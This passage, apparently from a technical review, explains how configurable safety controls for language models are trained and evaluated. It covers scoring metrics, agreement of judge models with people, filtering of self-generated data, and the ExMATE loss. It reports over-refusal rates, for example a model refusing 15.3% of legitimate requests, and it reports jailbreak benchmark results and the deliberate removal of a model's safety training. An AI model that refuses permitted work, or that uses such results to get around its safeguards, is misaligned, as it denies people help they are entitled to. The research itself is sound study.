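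The formula that Zhang and colleagues printed in 2024 adds up the products for all prompts but divides only by the number of configs, so with 40 prompts per config, a score could reach 40. Their reported scores are all below 1 and look like averages over answers. For example, their fine-tuned Llama model scored 0.597 on CoSApien, their human-written test of 200 prompts. It gave helpful safe answers to 77% of the prompts and helpful unsafe answers to 8%, so the score fits an average over answers if the helpful answers had a mean helpfulness of about 0.87. The formula that Si and colleagues print, both for their three-mode model and for PACT, divides by the number of answers.

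The CoSA-Score also depends on the mix of prompts. In their tests of PACT, Si and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It was safe 98.3% of the time, but its helpfulness was 0.030 and its CoSA-Score was −0.003. They describe this as blanket rejection and prefer answers that offer a safe alternative, which can earn a positive score. But a refusal may be the right answer to many of these requests, and it earns no credit under the CoSA-Score. A clearly negative score, such as Qwen3-8B's −0.404 on the attack prompts in WildJailbreak, is easier to interpret. That model's helpfulness was 0.810, but its answers were safe only 31.2% of the time.

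Since $f$ has only two values, a slight breach of the rules lowers the score as much as a catastrophic one if the answers are equally helpful. An unsafe answer that is not helpful at all doesn't lower the score. An operator who cares most about the worst answers has to look at them separately.

### Requested and observed modes

For a model with named modes, a tester can count how often each requested mode leads to each kind of answer. A classifier labels the answers, and the results go in a table with a row for every requested mode $a$ and a column for every observed behaviour $b$:

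$$C_{ab} = \Pr[\text{observed behaviour } b \mid \text{requested mode } a]$$

Each row adds up to 1, and a perfect model would have 1 in every cell where $a$ and $b$ match. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, the table shows which modes the model confuses. This matters because answering in full when the operator requested refusals is a more serious mistake than refusing when the operator requested constructive answers.

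Some apparent mistakes are correct behaviour. Si and colleagues found that their model's unfiltered mode gave safe, constructive answers to half the prompts in XSTest. But 250 of the 450 prompts are harmless, and a good answer to a harmless prompt needn't be risky. The unfiltered mode gave risky answers to 71% of the unsafe prompts. The table is therefore most informative when the tester separates prompts where the modes should differ from prompts where they shouldn't. It also can't show how risky an answer is, because mildly risky and very dangerous answers get the same label.

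Si and colleagues also looked inside the model for a separation between the behaviours. For each answer they took the logits (raw token scores) at the point where the model chose the first token. They grouped the answers by observed behaviour and measured whether answers in the same group had similar logits. For answer $i$, let $a(i)$ be the average cosine distance to the others in its group, and $b(i)$ the average distance to the nearest other group. (Cosine distance depends on the angle between two lists of numbers.) Their Safety Alignment Margin is the average silhouette score, a standard measure of how distinct groups are:

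$$\text{SAM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

It ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 0 means that the groups overlap, and a negative value means that answers tend to be closer to another group than to their own. These are the results on 1,000 English jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training:

| Model and setting | Safety Alignment Margin |
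|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the starting model | 0.033 |
| Fine-tuned on constructive answers, then with DPO | −0.013 |
| Three-mode model, random string in place of a mode's name | 0.051 |
| Three-mode model, no system prompt | 0.031 |
| Three-mode model, all three modes together | 0.131 |

The margin of 0.131 is about four times that of the starting model, but still low on a scale that goes up to 1. The comparison is also uneven, because Si and colleagues pooled 3,000 answers from the three modes of their model, while each of the other figures comes from 1,000 answers at one setting. A different system prompt can change the logits even without training. To show that the training caused the separation, they would also have needed to run the starting model with three ordinary system prompts, one for each behaviour.

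Si and colleagues acknowledge that a low margin doesn't mean a model is unsafe. A high margin doesn't mean that a control is reliable either. Many refusals begin in similar ways, so the first token may separate them easily from other answers, but it reveals little about the rest of the answer, including how dangerous it is. The margin is evidence of how early the modes diverge, but the table of requested and observed modes is a better test of whether the control works.

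### Hypervolume for preference weights

Researchers evaluate preference weights by plotting the average safety and helpfulness scores at each weight, because the weights don't specify target scores to measure error against. The best possible results form the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where neither score can improve without lowering the other.

Hypervolume measures how much of the plot a set of results covers. The tester chooses a reference point $q$ that is worse than every result on both scores, and draws a rectangle from $q$ to each result. With two goals, the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together:

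$$\mathrm{HV}(P) = \mathrm{area}\Big(\bigcup_{p \in P} [q_1, p_1]\times[q_2, p_2]\Big)$$

Suppose the reference point is (0, 0), and a model's safety and helpfulness scores at three weights are (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9). The hypervolume is the total area covered by the rectangles between the reference point and each pair of scores, which is 0.54. A model that ignores the weights and always scores (0.8, 0.8) has a higher hypervolume, 0.64, because hypervolume increases with the quality of the answers as well as their range. The first model's hypervolume would also stay the same if its control worked backwards, with the safest answers at the lowest safety weight.

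He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, therefore add a measure of order, Kendall's tau. They rank the settings by requested weight and by the balance of the resulting scores, then compare every pair of settings:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

They also measure the average distance between the points, which is zero for a model that gives the same scores at every weight.

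Hypervolume and Kendall's tau can rank methods differently. In a test of harmlessness and helpfulness, He and colleagues compared rewarded soups, the model-merging method, with RiC, which puts desired reward scores in the prompt. RiC had the higher hypervolume (9.257 against 8.905), but rewarded soups had the higher tau (0.96 against 0.91). The test used 11 weights, which form 55 pairs, so a tau of 0.96 means one pair was in the wrong order.

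Tau can be perfect even when many individual answers move in the wrong direction, because each point is an average over prompts. Hypervolume depends on the scale of the reward models and on the reference point, so figures from different papers usually aren't comparable. He and colleagues used reward models instead of human raters, as is common, but they note that human evaluation would be stronger evidence.

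### How well judge models agree with people

For ordinary safety questions, judge models do fairly well. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two judge models and three people rated 80 examples for severity on a scale from 1 to 5. For final answers, the judges gave the same rating as a person 86.7% of the time, and agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. On whether an answer was unsafe, Cohen's kappa was 0.741. Kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

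$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compared GPT-4o's judgments with people's on 152 answers. GPT-4o agreed with people on 98.2% of safe labels, but was stricter about what counted as unsafe and about how informative an answer was. If a judge is equally strict at every setting, it may still rank the settings correctly, but its scores will all be too low.

Studies of adjustable safety use human checks for different things. Si and colleagues reviewed 2,540 of their classifier's labels by hand and found 97.5% of them correct. Zhang and colleagues checked 600 test prompts and agreed with 89.8% of the automatic labels, but those labels describe the risks in the prompt, so the check doesn't show how well the judge model graded answers. On CoSApien, they had one person grade all the answers for consistency. This avoids the errors of a judge model, but it doesn't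 show how often a second person would have disagreed.

Si and colleagues noticed that a single evaluator sometimes misjudged answers, so they later took a majority vote of three public safety models. If each model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Voting doesn't improve accuracy if all three models make the same mistakes.

Judges can also disagree because they apply different standards. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared six judge models in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. The judges agreed fairly well about violence but much less about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of that advice as unsafe, reasoning that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges mostly accepted it. A majority vote would overrule Haiku,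 but the correct label depends on the operator's policy.

High agreement can be misleading when almost all answers get the same label. If two judges each call 98% of answers safe at random, they will agree about 96% of the time. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the same answers into five languages and found that one judge's verdicts on whether the advice was safe matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. They caution that alpha becomes unstable when one label is so common. A test with a more even mix of safe and unsafe answers would give a clearer result.

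### Judging by an unusual policy

A judge that agrees with people about ordinary safety may still fail to apply an operator's own rules. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested this by changing the definition of safety in the instructions given to 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted every mention of a risky topic as unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources. On a set of prompts in four languages, the new definitions required changes to more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average.

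The judges were just as accurate under the standard definition when the researchers deleted that definition from the instructions. This suggests that the judges were relying on standards learned in training. Most could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't conflict with those standards. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most classified every example correctly, but the Claude models and one small model misclassified 15% to 45% of the texts that were harmful by ordinary standards.

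Alloula and colleagues then replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, but kept the rules the same. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new definitions, though still fewer than required. This shows that much of the problem came from the idea of safety, not from difficulty understanding the rules.

A judge that applies fixed standards instead of the config can make a working control look weaker than it is. If a game studio allows bloody fights, the judge may still mark one as unsafe, and a model that followed the config loses credit. The judge may also accept a story that mentions wine when a publisher has forbidden any mention of alcohol, so a model that ignored the config avoids a penalty. A vote among several judges won't correct this if they learned similar standards. A tester can reduce the problem by using neutral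 labels and by having people check verdicts on the rules that differ most from ordinary practice.

Requests that are only partly allowed are even harder. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks a game studio's model for two parallel scenes, a duel with wooden swords and a sexual encounter, but the config permits only the duel. The best answer includes the duel and leaves out the sexual encounter. A judge has to decide which parts of the answer break the rules, so a general label of safe or unsafe isn't enough.

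CoSApien contains 21 such prompts. Si and colleagues left them out when they tested PACT because their safety evaluators couldn't reliably tell whether the risky parts of an answer matched the policy. Leaving them out probably made the remaining labels more accurate, but it also made the test easier, since Zhang and colleagues had found that unsafe content was a particular problem on these prompts. PACT's results on the other 179 prompts are therefore not directly comparable with results on all 200.

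## Training data without new human labels

A model has to see examples of what each setting means before it can follow a control. A method works without extra human annotation if nobody writes or rates answers for the new training stage, though it usually still relies on earlier human work. Tuan and colleagues reused the two reward models that Meta had trained on human comparisons and then used to train Llama 2's chat model. Their prompts came from Llama 2's training set, and annotators had written many of them.

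Some methods also need people to write a policy or a template, and a careful developer will have someone check a sample of a judge model's verdicts. This check fits the definition if the developer uses it only to decide whether to trust the judge. It's less clear whether a method fits if the developer uses people's ratings to improve the judge.

### Borderline cases

OpenAI's rule-based rewards are the closest call. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, split a safety policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology or judgmental language. A language model acting as a grader estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true. A weighted sum of these estimates is then added to the ordinary helpfulness reward:

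$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ to synthetic answers, which they ranked by the policy's rules. But they also labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the wording of the grader's prompts. Strictly, this fails the definition of training without new human labels, because people rated answers for the new training stage. They rated far fewer, though, than for the human-data model that OpenAI trained as a comparison, where annotators rated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, or roughly 27,000 answers.

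When researchers graded answers without knowing which model had written them, the model trained on human ratings produced no disallowed content but refused 15.3% of the requests it should have fulfilled. The model trained with rule-based rewards produced disallowed content in 2.7% of its answers and wrongly refused 3.0% of requests. Collecting more human labels also doesn't always make them better. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries.

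*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) removed human labels for harm but kept them for helpfulness. A model criticized and revised its own harmful answers according to about ten written principles. A model then compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and these comparisons became training data for a reward model. The method therefore needs no new human labels for safety, but it avoids them for helpfulness only if the human comparisons already exist, as many did from Anthropic's earlier work.

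In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a base model write reasoning and answers for 185,000 existing prompts, and a judge model picked the best. On Qwen3-8B, training on this material cut the average attack success rate from 25.4% to 4.9%. However, every prompt came with a safe-or-unsafe label and a reference answer, and the base model saw both when answering. If an existing dataset supplies them, nobody has to produce anything new, but a developer who wants to add a prompt must first get a label and a good answer for it, whereas Tuan and colleagues' pipeline needs only the prompt.

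### From prompts to control tokens

The pipeline starts with a prompt $x$ from the chat model's own training data. The model writes several answers to it, and the existing reward models score each answer $y$ for helpfulness and for safety. Raw reward scores have no fixed range, so Tuan and colleagues put them through $\sigma$, the same function as in the reward model's loss:

$$\tilde{s}_{\text{help}} = \sigma\big(r_{\text{help}}(x,y)\big), \qquad \tilde{s}_{\text{safe}} = \sigma\big(r_{\text{safe}}(x,y)\big)$$

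A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes about 0.12. The converted helpfulness and harmlessness scores then go into a control token, such as `[helpful=0.8808][harmless=0.1192]`. Each training example consists of the prompt, the token and the answer.

The model answers a prompt as it normally would, and that answer's safety and helpfulness scores become the requested settings in the training example. A developer could instead tell the model to write an unsafe answer and label it unsafe, which is how some models with named modes get their data. The label would then be wrong whenever the model didn't follow the instruction. Scoring afterwards avoids this error, but the developer gets only the kinds of answers the model tends to give.

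### What is wrong with the raw data

Tuan and colleagues found three problems with these examples. One is that the scores are long decimals, which are hard for a language model to interpret. Another is that many scores are nearly identical. The tokens `[harmless=0.8808]` and `[harmless=0.8793]` look like different instructions, but the answers they label are about equally safe.

The remaining fault is a shortcut: the model can learn to predict the answer from the prompt and ignore the token. (Tuan and colleagues call it a backdoor, though it has nothing to do with security.) Suppose each prompt appears with only one answer. A model that has memorized which answer belongs to which prompt can't lower its loss any further by reading the token. In general, the most that the token can take off the average loss is

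$$H(Y\mid X) - H(Y\mid X,C) = I(Y;C\mid X)$$

where $X$, $Y$ and $C$ are the prompt, answer and control token in the training data. The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the answer is, given what comes after the bar. The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the token reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the prompt. It is zero if all the answers to each prompt have the same token.

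### Extreme-case filtering

Tuan and colleagues address this with a filter they call MOEC, for "more than one extreme case". An answer is extreme if each of its two scores is either at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. They keep a prompt only if it has more than one extreme answer, so that the same prompt can appear with different tokens. They then round low scores to 0.2 and high scores to 1. If several answers to a prompt have the same pair of rounded scores, they keep one at random.

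Here is an invented example for the prompt "How can I stay awake all night to study?"

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A timetable with breaks, water and a nap | 0.9204 | 0.9713 | Candidate for `[helpful=1][harmless=1]` |
| A similar timetable with snacks and a walk | 0.9178 | 0.9655 | Candidate for the same token |
| A handful of caffeine pills every hour | 0.8391 | 0.0846 | Kept as `[helpful=1][harmless=0.2]` |
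| "Try to stay interested" | 0.3862 | 0.9530 | Dropped, since its helpfulness is not extreme |

Rounding removes the long decimals and gives the two timetables the same token. One timetable and the caffeine answer remain. Both examples have the same prompt, so only the token can explain the difference between the answers. A model that ignores the token can at best give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2 (about 0.69) per answer, while a model that uses it can bring the loss close to zero.

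If all four answers had been good timetables, the prompt would have been no use for this purpose. The barbecue prompt from earlier probably has this problem, because its answers are nearly always safe. Filtering therefore favours prompts whose answers vary, so the model trains on few ordinary harmless requests, where it's least clear what a low safety level should mean.

The filter also leaves only four possible tokens. The training data has no requests for a safety level of 0.5, so the model has to generalize to that setting from other levels. The levels in the data are also imprecise. The label 0.2 covers every score from 0 to 0.2, so an answer that matches the training data perfectly can still be off by as much as 0.2.

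Self-MOA, a later method introduced in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026), selects prompts in a similar way but much less strictly. It keeps a prompt if the standard deviation of its answers' scores is above 0.01 for either safety or helpfulness. It then pairs the answer with the highest helpfulness score with the lowest, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, and keeps pairs that differ by more than 0.1 on either score. Self-MOA trains the model to a fixed balance between safety and helpfulness, not an adjustable one, so it needs contrasts between answers but no control tokens.

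### Filtered data, more data and a different starting model

To test the filter, Tuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on three versions of the data. The raw version skipped the filter, and the oversampled version repeated examples with rare scores to balance the distribution. They used a validation set of 2,000 prompts, half for safety and half for helpfulness. These are the results with the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning:

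| Data | Relative size | Safety: macro correlation | Safety: binary test | Helpfulness: macro correlation | Helpfulness: binary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 4 | **0.494** | 0.728 | 0.114 | 0.565 |
| Oversampled | 2 | 0.479 | **0.750** | 0.108 | 0.561 |
| Filtered | 1 | 0.430 | 0.712 | **0.147** | **0.586** |

Filtering gave the best control of helpfulness while using about a quarter of the raw data, but it made control of safety slightly worse on these two measures. The model learned safety control well from unfiltered examples, so the shortcut can't have been a serious obstacle there. Most likely the model didn't memorize each prompt's answer and could still learn what the tokens meant by comparing different prompts.

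The gain for helpfulness is small as well. If each of the 1,000 helpfulness prompts contributed one comparison to the binary test, each result would have a standard error of about 0.016, so a difference of 0.021 could easily be chance. But the macro correlation also improved when Tuan and colleagues repeated the comparison with other training losses, which makes a real effect more plausible, though the saving in data is the clearer benefit.

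Part of the raw data's advantage on safety may come from its size. When Tuan and colleagues used eight times as much filtered data, the macro correlation for safety rose from 0.430 to 0.484, and the binary test from 0.712 to 0.754. Helpfulness barely changed, with its macro correlation rising from 0.147 to 0.161 and its binary test falling from 0.586 to 0.578. A larger sample from the same model, scored by the same reward models, has more examples of every kind in about the same proportions. If the problem with helpfulness lies in those proportions or in the scores, more of the same data won't fix it.

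Another experiment started from the Llama 2 base model, which has had no safety training. Safety training apparently didn't make the chat model harder to control, even though it had made that model more cautious. The macro correlation for safety was 0.425 with the base model and 0.428 with the chat model. For helpfulness, it was 0.242 with the base model and 0.284 with the chat model.

However, the base model learned from the chat model's answers, so its data weren't self-generated. The experiment shows that a different set of weights can learn roughly as well from the same examples. It doesn't show what would have happened if the base model had written the answers itself, in which case many more of them might have been helpful but unsafe.

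### The case for a model's own answers

Tuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a model on data it generated itself can make its safety and helpfulness adjustable, drawing on knowledge the model already has. This requires that the model can produce the whole range of answers, that a scorer can distinguish them, and that fine-tuning can link each kind of answer to a token. If all three conditions hold, neither new human labels nor a stronger model should be necessary.

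A stronger model could write the answers instead, but the model being trained may then pick up the stronger model's habits. Si and colleagues were concerned about this when they had their three-mode model generate its own data. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports such an effect in models that reason about images as well as text. It compares several sets of safety data written by outside teacher models. Training on these sets made attacks much less successful, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests and made the model's outputs less like the original model's.

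There is also a mathematical reason to prefer a model's own answers, which Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, set out for safety training. Suppose a filter accepts a share $\alpha$ of the original model's answers to a prompt. The accepted answers then have the distribution $\pi^+ = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\alpha$. Let $q$ be the distribution of any other set of training answers that would pass the filter. Substituting $\alpha\pi^+$ for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the KL divergence gives

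$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\log\alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi^+)$$

The term $-\log\alpha$ is the same whoever writes the answers. The other term is zero only if the answers have the same distribution as the model's own accepted answers. Fitting a teacher's answers that don't match this distribution therefore requires the model to change more than the filter does. *ThinkSafe* acknowledges that a smaller change doesn't guarantee a better result, but self-generated data did better in its experiments. On Qwen3-0.6B, self-generated data cut harmful answers on HarmBench from 68% to 40%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 5.2% to 6.4%. With STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples written by a larger model, harmful answers fell only to 57% and refusals of harmless prompts rose to 22.4%.

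Saha and colleagues tested Self-MOA, which trains models on self-generated data, on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. On attack prompts, it improved safety by 17.1% over the same training algorithm applied to about 70,000 human-annotated examples, while using as little as one eleventh of the data. But Self-MOA also keeps generating new attack prompts aimed at each model's current weaknesses, and these could account for much of the gain. The comparison therefore doesn't show that automatic labels are as good as human ones.

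### When the model rarely gives the answer needed

The weakest assumption is that the model can produce answers across the whole range of safety and helpfulness. Helpful but unsafe answers were rare in Tuan and colleagues' filtered data because the chat model's earlier training had taught it to put safety first. The model needs those answers to learn what `[helpful=1][harmless=0.2]` means, so they are essential for controlling the two settings separately.

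Sampling more answers can supply the missing examples, but it takes a lot of compute. If a model gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, ten samples will include at least one in about 10% of cases, and a hundred samples in about 63%. If "accepted" in the equation from *ThinkSafe* means "has the scores that the token requests", $-\log\alpha$ is 0.69 for a kind of answer that the model gives half the time and 4.6 for one that it gives 1% of the time. The setting with the fewest examples therefore also requires the largest change in the model.

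Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, help explain why the samples are so alike. They measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

$$B(x) = \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the length of the answer and $H$ its total entropy. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the training that turns a base model into a chat model cut the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5. At the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2, which leaves hardly any choice about how to begin. An answer that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, so sampling many answers can produce the same one in slightly different words. The tests used exam questions, news and stories, so the narrowing may be stronger or weaker for risky requests.

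A model may still be able to give answers that it rarely gives. When Yang and colleagues started a base model's answer with a few words in the style of a chat model, its branching factor (roughly, the number of plausible next words) quickly dropped, as it does in chat models. They suggest that chat training mostly steers a model toward answers that the base model could already give. If so, the chat model may still be able to give the other answers, and the difficulty is getting it to do so.

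*ThinkSafe* deals with the opposite shortage. Its reasoning models comply with harmful requests so often that ordinary sampling can yield few refusals, so the researchers tell the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. This produces more usable answers, but it can also change which refusals are most common, in which case the training data no longer exactly match the model's own distribution. Saha and colleagues instead fine-tuned their models on 15,582 harmful questions and answers to remove the existing safety training before generating any data. They wanted a clean baseline, but as a result their study doesn't show how much variety a normal chat model would have supplied.

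### When the scores are wrong

A mistake by the scorer becomes a wrong instruction in the training data. Suppose half the answers are safe, and the scorer mislabels a share $e$ of both the safe and the unsafe ones. Among answers labelled safe, a share $1-e$ really are safe, and among those labelled unsafe, a share $e$ are. The real difference between the groups is

$$(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e$$

If 20% of labels are wrong, a model that learns the data perfectly will show only 60% of the intended difference.

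Extreme-case filtering should reduce these errors, because reward models are more accurate when two answers differ greatly. Meta's safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of the pairs where they found one answer significantly better, but on 55.3% of the pairs they found almost equal. For the helpfulness reward model, the figures were 80.7% and 54.7%. Clear differences were harder to score for helpfulness than for safety, which may be one reason why the helpfulness control worked less well. The earlier comparison with held-out scorers showed that reward models can also disagree completely about whether a kind refusal is helpful.

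Accuracy also depends on the grader's size. OpenAI's smallest grader judged the statements in its safety policy correctly 43.8% of the time, and its largest 93.6%. Mu and colleagues observed that language models judge narrow questions, such as whether an answer contains an apology, more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy.

An ordinary safety reward model also applies the same standard of safety to every answer, so it can't label training data for operators with different rules. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that adapts to the operator's safety rules, again without additional human annotation. Its F1 score, which combines the share of violations a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, was 94.6% on CoSApien but 75.8% on another test, DynaBench. Many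 methods for written policies instead use a judge model to label the data.

### When one combination is rare

Fine-tuning can clearly tie answers to a token to some extent, although the binary test for helpfulness came out not far above chance. An uneven distribution of scores makes the connection harder to learn. The ordinary loss averages over all examples, so if 2% are helpful but unsafe, they make up only about 2% of the average. The model can reach a low loss without learning that combination well. It may instead learn that a request for more safety usually comes with a more helpful answer, because most examples fit that pattern.

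Oversampling corrects the proportions but repeats the same few answers. In Tuan and colleagues' test, it controlled helpfulness no better than training on the raw data did. They therefore also changed the training objective, using a loss that penalizes the model for giving an answer under the wrong token and a reinforcement learning method that uses every combination of settings equally often.

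## Training objectives that make the control matter

Tuan and colleagues compared three training objectives: conditional language modelling, ExMATE (the loss with a penalty for wrong tokens) and reinforcement learning.

### Conditional language modelling

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the control token added to the input. For a prompt $x$, a control token $c$ and an answer $y$, the loss is

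$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLM}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)$$

The loss falls as the model gives the answer a higher probability. The words of the prompt don't count towards it. Tuan and colleagues also tried counting them, as in pretraining. With unfiltered data, this lowered the macro correlation for safety from 0.494 to 0.399 and for helpfulness from 0.114 to 0.061, but it made little difference with filtered data.

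This loss doesn't directly teach the model that an answer suited to one token is wrong for another. The model learns this indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. For the earlier prompt about staying awake to study, as the model learns to recommend caffeine pills under `[helpful=1][harmless=0.2]`, less probability remains for the sensible timetable under that token. This only happens when the training data contain examples with that token.

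### ExMATE and the wrong token

In *CausalDialogue*, Tuan, Albalak and colleagues (2022) designed ExMATE (exponential maximum average treatment effect) for chatbots that give much the same reply whatever someone has just said. They collected branching conversations from the video game *Fire Emblem: Three Houses* and paid people to write more branches. In this data, one conversation can continue with several lines, each with its own reply. They treated the line as a cause and the reply as its effect.

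In medicine, the average treatment effect is the average difference between outcomes with a treatment and without it. For adjustable safety, the control token is the treatment and the probability of an answer is the outcome. If $y_1$ belongs with token $c_1$ and $y_2$ with $c_2$, the effect is

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x,c_1) - \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x,c_2) + \pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,c_2) - \pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,c_1)\big]$$

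Suppose $y_1$ is the timetable and $y_2$ the caffeine pills. A model that ignores the token and gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an effect of 0. If each answer has a probability of 0.9 under its own token and 0.1 under the other, the effect is 1.6.

A developer can run the same prompt with both tokens and compute the difference exactly. Medical researchers have to estimate a treatment's effect from groups, because they can't both treat and not treat the same patient. The developer's comparison measures the token's effect on which answer the model chooses, but the judgement that an answer is safer still comes from the reward models that labelled it.

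For training, Tuan, Albalak and colleagues turned the effect into a loss. In the version for safety and helpfulness, $\hat c$ is a false token for the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ExMATE}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,c) + \exp\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,\hat c)\big)$$

The exponential undoes the logarithm, so the penalty is the answer's probability under the false token. Without the exponential, the penalty would be $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,\hat c)$. If the model's output did not depend on the token, this penalty would exactly cancel the rest of the loss, and the model would stop learning the answer. The penalty would also have no lower limit, and its gradient would grow as the probability approached zero. Tuan and colleagues report that the exponential was crucial in practice, because a penalty on the same scale as the rest of the loss can make the text less natural.

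The penalty helps when data is scarce because the model also learns about rare tokens from common answers. If a developer picks the false token at random from the three that don't match, a safe and helpful answer is a counterexample for `[helpful=1][harmless=0.2]` a third of the time. This teaches the model what not to write under that token, but it still needs real examples to learn what to write.

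Tuan and colleagues don't explain how they chose the false tokens, and the choice could matter. If the false token differs from the true one in both numbers, the model can distinguish them using the safety number alone. A false token that differs only in helpfulness encourages the model to use the helpfulness number.

### The length problem

Taken literally, the penalty in this formula almost vanishes for answers of normal length. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If an answer has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of $0.5^{50}$, or about $10^{-15}$. The gradient of the penalty is

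$$\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x,\hat c) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x,\hat c)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,\hat c)$$

so it shrinks by the same factor, and training would be practically identical to conditional language modelling.

Averaging over the answer's tokens solves this. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, give ExMATE in this form, with a weight $\beta$ on the penalty. In the notation used here, for an answer of $T$ tokens, it is

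$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t}) + \beta \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\hat c,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $y_t$ is one token of the answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. These are the values for the 50-token answer if the model gives each token a probability of 0.5 under both control tokens and $\beta$ is 1:

| Version | Loss under the true token | Penalty | Strength of the penalty's gradient relative to the rest |
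|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 34.7 | about $10^{-15}$ | about $10^{-15}$ |
| Averaged over tokens | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The published formulas don't show which version Tuan and colleagues used for safety and helpfulness. The formula in their paper has no length term, and neither does the one in *CausalDialogue*. Tuan's dissertation, *Achieving Human-like Chatbots from Reasoning and Optimization Perspectives* (2024), gives the averaged formula in its chapter on training losses and the unaveraged one in its chapter on safety.

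The ExMATE experiments probably averaged probabilities over the tokens in each answer. Tuan and Wang compared the whole-answer probabilities of replies in the game after the right line and after a wrong one, and the differences were below $10^{-26}$. The game's lines average about 17 words, and chat answers are usually much longer, so a penalty without averaging would be negligible there too. ExMATE also gave a higher macro correlation for helpfulness than conditional language modelling with raw, oversampled or filtered data, which would be surprising if the two losses were practically the same.

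### Other ways to penalize a bad match

Penalizing a well-written answer could teach the model to write badly. Tuan and Wang analysed this risk for cases where the same words are right in one context and wrong in another, which is also how control tokens work. If the model can't yet distinguish the contexts, the net push on a probability $u$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{u} - \beta$$

This is positive whenever $u$ is below $1/\beta$. When $\beta = 1$, the model therefore keeps learning to write the answer, but more slowly than it would without the penalty.

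Tuan and Wang tested ExMATE on the game dialogues against two other methods that lower the probability of bad examples. Unlikelihood training, which penalizes $-\log(1-p)$ for each token of a bad example, separated right contexts from wrong ones most strongly, but it made the model worse at predicting the correct replies than ordinary training did. The model trained with DPO learned almost nothing. DPO's derivation requires the term $Z$ to cancel, which happens only when two answers share the same input. Here one answer has two different inputs, so $Z(x,c)$ and $Z(x,\hat c)$ remain. ExMATE improved both the separation and the predictions.

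The improvements in actual conversation were small. In the original tests by Tuan, Albalak and colleagues, people rated replies in 100 dialogues from 1 to 5. ExMATE scored 3.40 for how well a reply fitted what had just been said, compared with 3.36 for ordinary training. It scored slightly lower for coherence, at 3.59 compared with 3.63, which the researchers attribute to penalizing natural sentences.

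### Rewarding answers that match the target

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a stored example of every combination. Tuan and colleagues draw a prompt and a pair of target levels at random, and the model writes an answer. The existing reward models then score it for helpfulness, $s_{\text{help}}$, and safety, $s_{\text{safe}}$. With targets $t_{\text{help}}$ and $t_{\text{safe}}$, the reward is

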